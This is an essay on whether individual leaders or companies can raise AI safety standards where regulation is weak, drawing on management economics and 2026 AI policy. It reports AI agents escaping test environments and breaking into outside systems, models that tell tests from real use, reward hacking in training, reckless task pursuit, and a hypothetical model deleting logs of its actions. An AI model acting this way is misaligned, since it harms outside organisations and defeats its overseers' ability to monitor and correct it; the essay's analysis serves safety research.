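# Can a few leaders or companies raise AI safety standards where outside oversight is weak?

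## What the question asks, and how weak oversight of AI companies is

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, arranged for evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture to work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. No law required the arrangement, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) called the first partnership of its kind in the field.

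Anthropic is one of a handful of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, answer research questions and work through long tasks on a computer without a person watching each step. Their makers have warned that the models could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or could act in ways nobody intended. Governments set rules for most dangerous products, such as medicines and aircraft, and check that companies follow them, but they have done much less of this for frontier AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, found in February that most risk management was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. So it matters whether a few motivated people or companies can raise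 safety standards by themselves. Researchers who study hospitals, civil services and industrial trade associations have asked much the same question for decades.

### Practice, oversight and leaders

Safety practice is what an organisation does to prevent harm, which can differ from its written policies. In July 2026, for example, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had intended these tests to run in sealed environments, but a configuration error gave them internet access. Someone who read only its testing policy would not have known about the incidents,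 and Anthropic itself did not know until the review.

External oversight is checking by an outside body that can get information from an organisation and impose consequences on it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost 2026) applies a similar definition, by the political scientist Mark Bovens, to AI. Bovens considers an organisation accountable when outsiders can observe its conduct, require it to justify that conduct before a competent body, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. Rost's best example is the US regulator of medical devices, which reviews devices before sale, keeps a database of injuries and malfunctions, questions manufacturers through advisory committees, and can order a recall. An evaluator invited in by a company may learn a great deal but cannot order anything, so Accenture's staff at Anthropic are not external oversight by this definition,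 however good their access.

A leader is a person, team or company that improves safety practice before anyone compels it to, and whose example others could follow. The head of a hospital ward, a small testing group or a company among its rivals can be a leader. Findings about strong managers do not necessarily apply to exemplary companies, because a company cannot give instructions to its competitors as the head of a ward can to its nurses.

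### Level, spread and durability

"Raising standards" can mean that the leader's own practice improves (level), that others adopt the improvement (spread), or that it lasts (durability). A leader can achieve one of these without the other two.

Suppose the head of testing at a company called Northlight decides that no model will take a hacking test until a second engineer has confirmed that the machine has no route to the internet. The check adds two days to every test. Escapes fall from six a year to none, so she has raised the company's safety standard. Engineers at two rival companies hear about the check at a conference and admire it, but they don't adopt it because two days is too long a delay in a month when they have a launch. A year and a half later, she takes another job. Her successor inherits a late product, and the second engineer goes back to writing code, so the checks stop.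 A researcher who visited Northlight only in the first year would have reported a success.

A safety document can also spread without raising the level of safety. One company might publish an impressive safety plan that all its rivals copy within a year, while none of the companies changes its testing. The popular idea that a careful company pulls its competitors up, often called a race to the top, is a claim about spread, so proof that one company is careful does not support it.

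The spread of safer practices also matters more in AI than in some of the fields that supply the evidence. A careless AI company's model can harm people however careful other companies are, whereas a clean hospital ward largely protects its own patients even if other hospitals are dirty.

### Four kinds of weak oversight

"Weak oversight" covers several situations, which affect people's motives differently. An industry may have no rule, a rule without inspection, inspection without penalty, or a credible threat of future rules. Similarly, a village road may have no speed limit; a limit, but no police who measure speed; a camera that photographs speeding drivers, but nobody who sends out the fines; or no limit yet, but a council that has promised to introduce one, with speed humps, after the next accident. A rule without inspection can carry a heavy fine on paper, but the fine rarely has any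 effect because nobody checks for violations.

A driver who slows down where there is no speed limit probably does it because she cares about the village. If the council is threatening to install speed humps, she may slow down only to avoid them, and she may speed up again once the council loses interest. An onlooker would see the same behaviour in both cases.

This is why evidence gathered under one kind of weak oversight may not hold under another. Imagine a study in which the members of a trade association cut their accident rate although no law required it. If a legislature was drafting such a law at the time, the threat of the law may have caused the drop, and crediting the association's leaders would make us expect too much of leaders who work without such a threat. A reforming manager in a ministry with good rules but no inspectors can at least point to the rules when colleagues object,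 while a safety lead in an industry with no rules has to devise a standard first and then win the argument for it. Inspection without penalties works mainly through embarrassment, which requires a published figure that outsiders can compare, such as a hospital's infection rate. Frontier AI companies have no agreed figure of that sort.

### What binds the companies in December 2026

The strongest law is the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had the power to enforce it. The law allows the Commission to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

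So far the office has asked companies for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after the escapes, and on 6 November it sent both companies more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why to reporters in Lisbon (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but the Commission did not know how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe, and had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, and a reporting duty cannot fix that.

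Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, since it largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market. No court has settled this. It is also unclear whether the Act requires companies to use outside evaluators. Virkkunen described this as an obligation for very capable models, while NPR reported that the Act only recommends it. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report in which unnamed sources expect formal investigations of both companies in December or January, but the Commission confirms only the requests for information. For now the EU belongs in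 the category of inspection without penalty, though that could change within months.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, meaning their own rules linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Neither law provides for inspections, so officials mostly rely on what developers, whistleblowers and journalists tell them. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, which comes closer to inspection. The value of these audits will depend on who picks the auditor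 and who acts on a bad report. California also moved toward audits in October, with new laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

No federal statute has displaced these laws. The White House and federal agencies spent a year trying to override state AI rules through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed policy statement, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Pressure can still lead states to change their laws without a federal statute. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the company xAI and the Justice Department, and the privacy group EPIC complained that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements.

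What Washington has instead is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. It sets out four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into other systems
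- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes them when they do not
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of both

The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Trump called the document "morally binding" but that it has no legal weight. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* quotes a line from the document that allows for later legislation: "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

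The Accord has become more definite since then. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The companies will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, but a company that misses one faces no legal consequence, and the Accord still does not count as a rule in the terms above.

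The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, is investigating the AI companies, an official confirmed to Reuters at the end of September. The inquiry amounts at most to inspection without penalty. The agency has no AI safety standard to apply. It could pursue a company that misdescribed its safeguards, but would have a harder case against one that truthfully described poor ones. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a federal group that Trump announced on 4 October to keep America ahead in AI, and the two roles are awkward to combine.

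The threat of future rules grew in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs promising investigations of AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier models, to expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. An outline she released on 19 November would also let stricter state laws stand, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). But the 56 Democratic senators are four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, and any bill would also need the signature of a president who prefers what he calls self-policing. New state laws seem more likely. For example, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States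 Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a panel in December that he will bring back a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers.

A single company therefore works under all four kinds of weak oversight at once. If one of OpenAI's agents escapes, the company can expect questions from the EU and must send California a report if the incident is serious enough. It has also promised the president that it will do better, and a less friendly Congress arrives in January. These pressures make it harder to interpret what the companies have done since the summer. A safety measure that a company adopted in the autumn of 2026 may show leadership, or it may be an attempt to avoid new regulation.

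### Frequent harms and rare ones

Another difficulty with borrowing evidence from older fields is that studies of hospitals, civil services and factories mostly count frequent, visible events, such as infections, missed shifts and spills. Suppose a ward treats 1,000 patients a year, and the number who pick up an infection falls from 50 to 25 the year after a new head nurse arrives. Luck alone would seldom produce a drop that large, so we can be fairly confident that something on the ward changed.

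Suppose a careless AI industry has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a few leaders cut that to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 90% (0.99¹⁰) to about 95% (0.995¹⁰). Because ten safe years are likely in either case, nobody could tell from the record that the leaders had halved the annual risk.

This affects the leaders as well as the researchers. The head nurse can use the infection figures to persuade her colleagues to keep a tiresome new routine. A safety lead who has prevented a catastrophe can show colleagues only the delay, because the catastrophe never happened. The industry also can't count on learning from its worst mistakes. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argues that checks have to come before release because the harm may be irreversible by the time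 a court can work out what went wrong.

Near misses are the obvious substitute because there are more of them to count. But they can also be rare and easy to overlook. Anthropic found three incidents in more than 140,000 test runs, fewer than one in 45,000, and only because it went back to look. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so a clean test record may make them look safer than they are. Evidence from wards and ministries can show whether leaders change what people do on an ordinary working day, whether others copy them and whether the change lasts, but not whether the new routine would stop a catastrophe. Whether the second engineer at Northlight would stop one depends on whether it would begin with an unnoticed internet connection.

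## How much difference one leader makes to an organisation

A leader effect is the part of a change in results that is due to the person in charge. To measure it, we would need to know what would have happened under somebody else, which nobody can observe directly. When escapes at Northlight fell from six a year to none, the head of testing may have been the cause. Northlight may also have bought better test software that year, or its engineers may already have been so careful that anyone in her job would have done well.

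Selection can look like a leader effect, because good organisations tend to attract good leaders. A hospital famous for clean wards can choose from many strong applicants for head nurse, so a ward run by an excellent nurse may have been clean before she arrived.

A change in luck can look like the effect of a new leader. Suppose a factory usually has about ten accidents a year, has sixteen one year and then replaces its manager. The next year it has ten again. The new manager gets the credit for preventing six accidents, although the number would probably have fallen whoever took the job. Organisations often change leaders after a bad year, so this mistake makes new leaders look better than they are.

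### Following managers from one office to another

Economists try to separate these explanations by following managers who move. If offices improve when a particular manager arrives and slip back when she leaves, she is probably the reason. The usual equation is:

result = office effect + manager effect + time effect + error

or, in symbols, yᵢₜ = αᵢ + θₘ + τₜ + uᵢₜ, where manager m runs office i in period t. The office effect α covers whatever is permanently good or bad about the office, such as its location. The manager effect θ is what the manager carries with her from one office to the next. The time effect τ covers anything that affects all offices alike in a given period, such as a recession, and the error u is everything else, including luck.

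Suppose two benefits offices, Harbour and Hill, record how many claims each worker processes in a month. Anna runs Harbour in the first year and Carl runs Hill. Carl then retires, Anna moves to Hill, and Ben, newly promoted, takes over Harbour.

| Office | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 110 (Anna) | 104 (Ben) |
| Hill | 80 (Carl) | 94 (Anna) |

In the agency's other offices, which kept their managers, each worker processed 4 more claims in the second year, so the time effect is 4.

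Anna had 30 more claims than Carl in the first year, but only 10 of those came from the difference between the two leaders. Hill improved by 14 when she replaced him, and 4 of those would have come anyway. The other 20 claims in the original gap came from the difference between their offices, since Anna herself got 110 at Harbour and 90 at Hill without the time effect. She is also 10 claims better than Ben, because Harbour fell by 6 under him when it should have risen by 4.

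This example assumes the error is zero. If a flood had closed Hill for part of the first year, Anna would get the credit for the recovery. With hundreds of movers, floods and lucky years should affect both good and bad managers and mostly cancel out. A tendency for good managers to go to good offices doesn't bias the estimates, because the office effect accounts for it. The method fails if good managers tend to arrive when an office is about to improve anyway.

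It can also underrate leaders whose work outlasts them. If Anna had left behind a routine that kept Harbour at 114 under Ben, he would have looked as good a manager as she was.

### What studies of movers found

*Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Fenizia, 2022) applies this equation to INPS, the Italian social security agency, which processes claims for pensions, unemployment benefit and disability benefit. The 2020 working-paper version covers 494 offices and 851 managers between 2011 and 2017, and about a quarter of the managers ran more than one office. The offices are easy to compare because they all follow the same rules and the agency weights each claim by the time it should take, from six minutes for an overdue pension payment to four hours for a mortgage.

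Fenizia found that a manager one standard deviation above the average, or better than roughly five in six of her colleagues, raised an office's productivity by 10%. Managers did this with almost no power to hire or fire. Differences between managers explained about 9% of the variation in productivity, while permanent differences between offices explained about three times as much. Fenizia also calculated that replacing the worst fifth of managers with average ones would raise the whole agency's productivity by only 2.9%.

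Most of the gain came from people leaving. When a better manager took over, more of the older workers retired, possibly because she had given their prestigious and better-paid tasks to others. The office then processed about as many claims with fewer staff, and its score for speed and accuracy did not fall. That is an improvement for a benefits office, but a team that tests AI models might become less safe if it ran the same number of tests with fewer people to check them. The 10% is therefore not an estimate of how much safer a good leader makes an organisation.

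Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, studied the Russian officials who buy goods for schools, hospitals and ministries. They compared prices for near-identical items across 16 million purchases from 2011 to 2016, during which organisations switched from one official to another 65,000 times. They rated each official by the prices she had paid for other organisations, so a lucky spell at the organisation being studied could not inflate her rating. Organisations that replaced an official from the worst-rated quarter of officials with one from the best-rated quarter paid 18% less on average. When the switch went the other way, prices rose by a similar amount. Officials and organisations together explained 39% of the variation in prices, and each accounted for about half of that.

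The better officials attracted more bidders. In one purchase of winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov, the official disqualified a firm for leaving the height of the sole and heel off its application. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid within 10% of its maximum price. Officials who paid less also tended to have fewer delays, cost overruns and other problems with their contracts, so they were not simply buying worse service. But these officials run auctions, not agencies, so the 18% is evidence more about individual skill than about leadership.

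The classic study of top executives is Bertrand and Schoar's *Managing with Style* (2003). It followed just over 500 senior executives who moved between about 600 large American companies from 1969 to 1999 and spent at least three years at each. An executive at the 75th percentile raised a company's return on assets (its profit relative to what it owns) by about 3 percentage points, and one at the 25th percentile lowered it by about as much. Executives also took their habits with them. If an executive's first company carried 1% more debt than expected, the second tended to carry about half a percent more than expected.

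These studies are strong evidence that leaders matter, but in all of them somebody was monitoring the results. INPS measured every office each quarter and audited 5% of its claims twice a year, and bonuses linked to productivity and quality made up 15% to 30% of a manager's pay. Russian officials bought under a federal law that required them to pay the lowest price, and anyone could look up their purchases on a public website. Shareholders watch profits. Managers in these jobs knew what counted as doing well, which is less clear for a safety lead in an industry with no rules.

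### Paul O'Neill at Alcoa

Paul O'Neill set out to improve safety when he became chief executive of the aluminium producer Alcoa in 1987. According to ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001), Alcoa had 1.86 lost-workday cases (injuries that keep someone off work) per 100 workers that year. EHS Today's *NSC 2013* (2013) gives a rate of 0.23 at the end of his 13 years, while O'Neill showed an audience a figure of 0.14 for February 2001, shortly after he left. The rate fell by about 90% by either figure.

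When Alcoa's managers told O'Neill, their new boss, that they were proud of the old figure, he replied that it was not good enough and set a goal of zero injuries at each of the company's 342 facilities in 43 countries. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Workplace Safety Improves Performance*, by a former head of the federal workplace-safety agency, explains that managers then had to understand the manufacturing process in detail and control it tightly, which also cut costs and improved quality. O'Neill had the names of injured employees displayed openly. When the company's lawyers warned that this would invite lawsuits, he offered to pay any damages himself, and he later said that nobody ever sued. He called an injury-free workplace "a precondition – not a priority", meaning that managers should not weigh it against other goals.

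A fall this large and steady is unlikely to be luck, but selection and the time effect are harder to rule out. O'Neill inherited a company that was already good at safety. He said in *'Zero is the Right Answer,' O'Neill Declares* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2013) that the US average in 1987 was 5.0, more than two and a half times Alcoa's 1.86. Other American workplaces may also have become safer during his tenure. An Alcoa press release issued under his successor, Alain Belda, compares the company's rate of 0.121 with a US industry rate of 1.8 for 2001. The two US figures may not count the same injuries, but if they do, Alcoa's rate would have fallen to about 0.67 (1.86 × 1.8 ÷ 5.0) had it only kept pace with the country. The actual rate was less than a fifth of that.

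So something at Alcoa probably changed that did not change elsewhere, though we can't tell from a single company how much of it was due to O'Neill. He had help from executives such as Bill O'Rourke, whom the Carnegie Council interviewed for *The Power of Safety* (2012). The rate also kept falling after O'Neill left and stood at 0.085 in 2013. Perhaps he had built routines that worked without him, or perhaps the company had other reasons to improve. A company can also lower its lost-workday rate by giving an injured worker a desk job instead of a day off, though none of these accounts suggests that Alcoa did this. Displaying names makes injuries harder to hide, but it could also make workers reluctant to report them.

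Alcoa's American plants also had external oversight, although Hicks (2025) quotes an account in which safety under O'Neill was not an issue that law or regulation mandated. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 already required American employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards and to record injuries, and federal inspectors could fine them. O'Neill went far beyond the law, which does not require zero injuries. Alcoa is therefore good evidence that a leader can raise practice well above a legal minimum, but much weaker evidence about what a leader can do without one. O'Neill also had an injury rate to work with at Alcoa, whereas when he became US Treasury secretary in 2001, he found that nobody at the department knew its rate.

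### Objections to the evidence

Managers do not move at random. The personnel department at INPS chose among candidates case by case and tended to put better managers in less productive offices. The office effect accounts for that pattern, but not for good managers who arrive just as an office is recovering. Fenizia therefore looked at the year before each change of manager and found that productivity was roughly flat. Best and colleagues likewise found no sign that organisations were improving before they switched to a better official. Bertrand and Schoar repeated their analysis as if each executive had joined the second company three years earlier than he had, and the effects almost disappeared.

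Some managers also leave for reasons unrelated to how their office is doing. Italy capped top public salaries in 2014. Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Salary Caps for Public Managers and Public Sector Performance* that the cap made affected managers 10 percentage points more likely to move to the private sector, though they still chose whether to leave. The most productive were especially likely to go. The researchers estimate that the cap made public management about 2% less productive and saved only 0.1% of public employment costs.

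These replies work better for public offices than for companies. Bertrand and Schoar do not claim to have measured a causal effect, and they write that companies do not choose executives at random. If the board of an AI company decided to become more careful and hired a cautious chief executive to carry out that decision, practice would change only when she arrived. A test that pretended she had arrived three years earlier would therefore find nothing wrong, even though the board deserved much of the credit.

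Safety is also much harder to measure than the number of claims or the price of boots. The best evidence that leaders affect safety comes from hospitals, where a manager's failures can kill people. Muñoz and Otero Ruiz-Tagle (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, studied a reform in Chile that introduced competitive recruitment and better pay for the chief executives of public hospitals. Deaths in the hospitals fell by 8%, and a change in the mix of patients did not explain the drop. The gains came from hospitals that recruited better chief executives.

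However, according to Fenizia, *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) found that the chief executives of large public hospitals in England made no difference to performance. This may be compatible with the Chilean result, because the Chilean reform replaced doctors who had no management training with people who had studied management, while the English chief executives may have been more alike. If so, hiring a different kind of leader could matter even where replacing one experienced leader with another does not.

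Frontier AI companies do less routine work than a benefits office, and in theory this may make their leaders matter more. Dessein and Santos argue in *Managerial Style and Attention* that managers in complex environments spend their limited attention in ways that magnify small differences in expertise. A chief executive who knows a little more about security than her rival might then run a much more secure company. This argument rests on a theoretical model, and even the hospital studies, which are empirical, measure frequent harms rather than rare catastrophes.

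A strong leader can also lower standards, and the evidence supports this objection. The executives who cut returns by 3 percentage points had the same authority as those who raised them, and a Russian organisation lost about as much from a bad official as it gained from a good one. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, tracked executives as they moved between companies and found that who was in charge also helped to explain how exposed a company was to market-wide risks. At Northlight, the power that let one head of testing add a two-day check also let her successor drop it.

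Much therefore depends on who chooses the leader and what those people want. Bertrand and Schoar found that executives who raised profits were more common at companies where large shareholders held more of the stock, perhaps because those shareholders, who presumably cared about profit, picked executives more carefully. If the owners of an AI company mostly want to release models before their rivals, choosing carefully will get them a leader who is good at releasing models quickly.

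## What leaders need besides good intentions

Even if an AI company's owners choose a leader who cares about safety, she may fail if she lacks the managerial capacity to put her decisions into practice. That capacity consists of the authority to stop work, skilled staff, timely information, and routines that continue when she is busy elsewhere. It is separate from motivation, which is how much she wants the result and how hard she will work for it.

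Suppose two AI companies, Fernhill and Castlegate, each plan to release a model on a Monday. The Thursday before, testers at both companies find that the model deleted the record of its own actions in 3 of 200 trial runs. Ines, Fernhill's head of safety, has the authority to halt a release, and she delays this one by eight days while her team finds the cause. Ruth, Castlegate's head of safety, can only advise. She writes a memo that night and calls the chief executive twice on Friday, but he decides that 3 in 200 is not many, and the model goes out on Monday. Ruth cares as much as Ines does and worked longer hours that week, but an outsider who saw only the two releases might think she was careless.

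Ines needed more than the power to halt the release. Without people who could trace the fault, she would have halted it without knowing what to fix, and her chief executive would soon have lost patience. If she had not heard about the problem until Tuesday, the release would already have gone out. And without a routine that made the testers read the records of their runs, they would have found the deletions only by luck.

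Ines needs all four parts at once, so one weak part can make the others ineffective. Suppose each part works nine times in ten when a problem comes up, and the failures are independent. Ines then stops about 66% of bad releases (0.9⁴). If the news reaches her in time only once in ten, she stops about 7% (0.9³ × 0.1). Better staff and firmer powers would then hardly help, since she would stop at most 10% even if they worked perfectly.

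### A trial in Indian weaving mills

Real cases where capacity changes but motivation stays the same are hard to find. The closest is a randomised trial that Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues ran with a consulting company between 2008 and 2010, in 28 plants belonging to 17 Indian firms that weave cotton cloth. Consultants spent a month diagnosing what each experimental plant did badly. They then spent four more months helping the treatment plants with 38 practices, such as recording defects in the cloth, servicing the looms on a schedule and keeping count of the yarn in stock, while the control plants got only the diagnosis.

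*Does Management Matter?* (2013), the first report on the trial, found that the treatment plants went from using about a quarter of the practices to almost two-thirds, and that their productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Their owners had wanted to make money all along, but many had not heard of the practices or did not believe they would be profitable. The researchers chose at random which plants got the extra help, so the owners in the two groups should have been about equally keen on profit, although a trial with only 17 firms can't guarantee it.

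When the researchers returned nine years after the experiment, they found that the treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control plants (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020, *Do Management Interventions Last?*). A summary by the Innovation Growth Lab adds that plants with the full treatment had cut their workforce by a quarter, which left them with 26.7% more looms per employee. When the researchers asked why practices had lapsed, two of the most common answers were that a manager had left and that the firm's directors had no time. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, where the same owners could order them, but few to other firms.

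The results from the mills are encouraging for a leader who wants to do better but doesn't know how, because someone can teach her staff a routine in a few months and part of it may still be in use a decade later. But the mills' routines paid for themselves, since a plant that stops recording defects soon has more spoiled cloth to explain to its customers. An AI company that stops double-checking its safety tests gets its results sooner and will usually notice nothing wrong, so I expect safety routines to lapse faster than the mills' did unless someone protects them.

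### Who should decide

The trial leaves open how much a leader should trust her staff's judgement rather than give them targets and watch them closely. Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, compared these approaches in the Nigerian civil service. They hand-coded independent engineers' assessments of how far about 4,700 public projects had progressed. Most of the projects were for things such as boreholes, buildings and small dams. The engineers found that 38% had never started and only 31% were complete.

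To score management, the researchers adapted a survey that economists had developed for factories. They asked officials how their organisation worked and scored the answers. One score covered how much freedom and flexibility officials had in their work (autonomy), and another covered how the organisation tracked and rewarded its staff's work (incentives and monitoring). They expected a high score on either to go with better results, as it does in private companies. They then compared organisations that ran the same types of project, so that an agency with many dams, 79% of which never started, would not look badly managed next to one that ran training courses.

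Greater autonomy was associated with more finished projects, while greater use of incentives and monitoring was associated with fewer. In *Management and bureaucratic effectiveness*, Rasul, Rogger and Williams (2017) repeated the study in Ghana, surveying nearly 3,000 civil servants, and found the same pattern. The table shows the change associated with a score one standard deviation higher.

| | Nigeria | Ghana |
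|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4,721 | 3,628 |
| Source for completion | independent engineers | the organisations' own reports |
| Share never started | 38% | 21% |
| More autonomy: chance that a project starts | 15% higher | 20% higher |
| More autonomy: chance that it is completed | 16% higher | 27% higher |
| More incentives and monitoring: chance that it starts | 16% lower | 8% lower |

The data from each country help make up for a weakness in the other's. Ghana's organisations reported on their own progress, so a lax one could have exaggerated it, but Nigeria's engineers had no such reason to exaggerate. Nigeria's projects were mostly construction, while almost three-quarters of Ghana's were office work such as training, budgeting and drafting policy.

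The 2014 version of *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* suggests two reasons why monitoring goes with worse results. One is that officials juggle many tasks and the incentives reward the wrong ones. For example, an official who looks after boreholes in ten villages, and whose appraisal counts the site reports she files, will file all ten on time but may not get to the land dispute that has stopped drilling in one village. The other is that much of the assessment depends on a superior's opinion, which gives officials a reason to please the superior. The later Ghanaian analysis, *Management, organizational performance, and task clarity* (Rasul and colleagues, 2020), fits the first explanation, that monitoring measures the wrong things. It found that incentives and monitoring did less harm where it was clear beforehand what a task involved, though they still did not help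 on average.

Cause and effect may run the other way. A minister may send monitors into an agency that is failing and leave alone one that is doing well. Nobody assigned autonomy at random in either country, and the studies describe their findings as correlations. I think they are good evidence that tight control does not fix a weak organisation, and weaker evidence that it damages a sound one.

Dan Honig, a political scientist, reached a similar view by studying foreign aid. His book *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) uses ratings of more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies to compare agencies that let their field staff decide with agencies that control them from headquarters. All of them tended to do worse in unstable countries, but the agencies that trusted their field staff declined less. Honig argues that field staff know things they cannot put in a report, such as which official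 in the local health ministry gets work done, and can change course when the plan stops making sense. Targets from headquarters make them stick to the plan, since that is what headquarters can measure.

He does not claim that judgement always works better than control. Control works well enough when headquarters can easily verify the result and the number it tracks is close to what it wants, as with kilometres of road. Judgement also needs staff who are competent and want the project to succeed, because a field officer who takes bribes will do more damage with more freedom.

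Some safety work at an AI company suits fixed rules, and some takes judgement. Anyone can check whether a test machine has a route to the internet, so a fixed rule works well there. Deciding whether a model's odd behaviour in a test is a fluke or a warning takes judgement, and a weekly target for completed tests would only discourage people from stopping to look. Junior staff should have wide freedom to stop work and much less freedom to approve it, because an unnecessary stop delays work by a few days, while a mistake about a model can hurt people far outside the company.

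### Anthropic's test incidents

Anthropic says openly that it cares about safety, and it has money and skilled engineers, but it still had three accidents during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026. In each one, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that ran the test environment. Neither company knew about the open connection.

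Anthropic had the authority to act but learned of the problem late. It began reviewing its records on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own escape, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By Friday it had found all three incidents. The earliest dated from April, so the records had been available for about three months, but nobody had read the right ones. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have warned it.

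Routine precautions were missing too. Anthropic lists steps that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: checking every path to the internet before a test began, watching the tests as they ran, and reading the records more thoroughly afterwards. None of these requires a scientific discovery.

Anthropic had already moved some of its staff to security. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which it published on 31 August, describes a company-wide push that began in early April because the security team thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left the training of new models to help, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.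 The teams cut the number of accounts with access to the models' files, for example, and blocked outgoing traffic from the computing clusters by default.

The engineers began this work months before the July disclosure, and the incidents went unnoticed while they worked. Anthropic admits that the push missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". It had checked some high-risk tests as they ran, but mostly it had only run automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. A company can assign 150 people to fix its defences and still leave a gap if it doesn't know where the danger is.

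Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed between July and August. In July, it said they were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own aims or conduct). In August, it still cited operational failure but also identified two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model shown evidence that the internet was real could reason its way back to the belief that it was in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also said that its own false statement about internet access may have confused the models, and that its analysis was not finished.

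A shortage of capacity may also partly explain faults in the models themselves. Claude learns some of its skills in training environments, which are practice tasks that reward success. If a task has a flaw, a model can earn the reward by cheating, and may learn to cheat elsewhere. By the spring, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than it could vet them, and the ones its automated monitors flagged were waiting for a person to review them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use. I argued above against this kind of discretion to let things pass, and Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

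To test whether such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The company's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. This supports the idea that poor vetting can produce reckless models, but it does not show that poor vetting caused these incidents. Anthropic suspects that cheating in training contributed to them but says it was not the only cause. The company was also testing a theory about its own accidents that reflects well on its spring clean-up.

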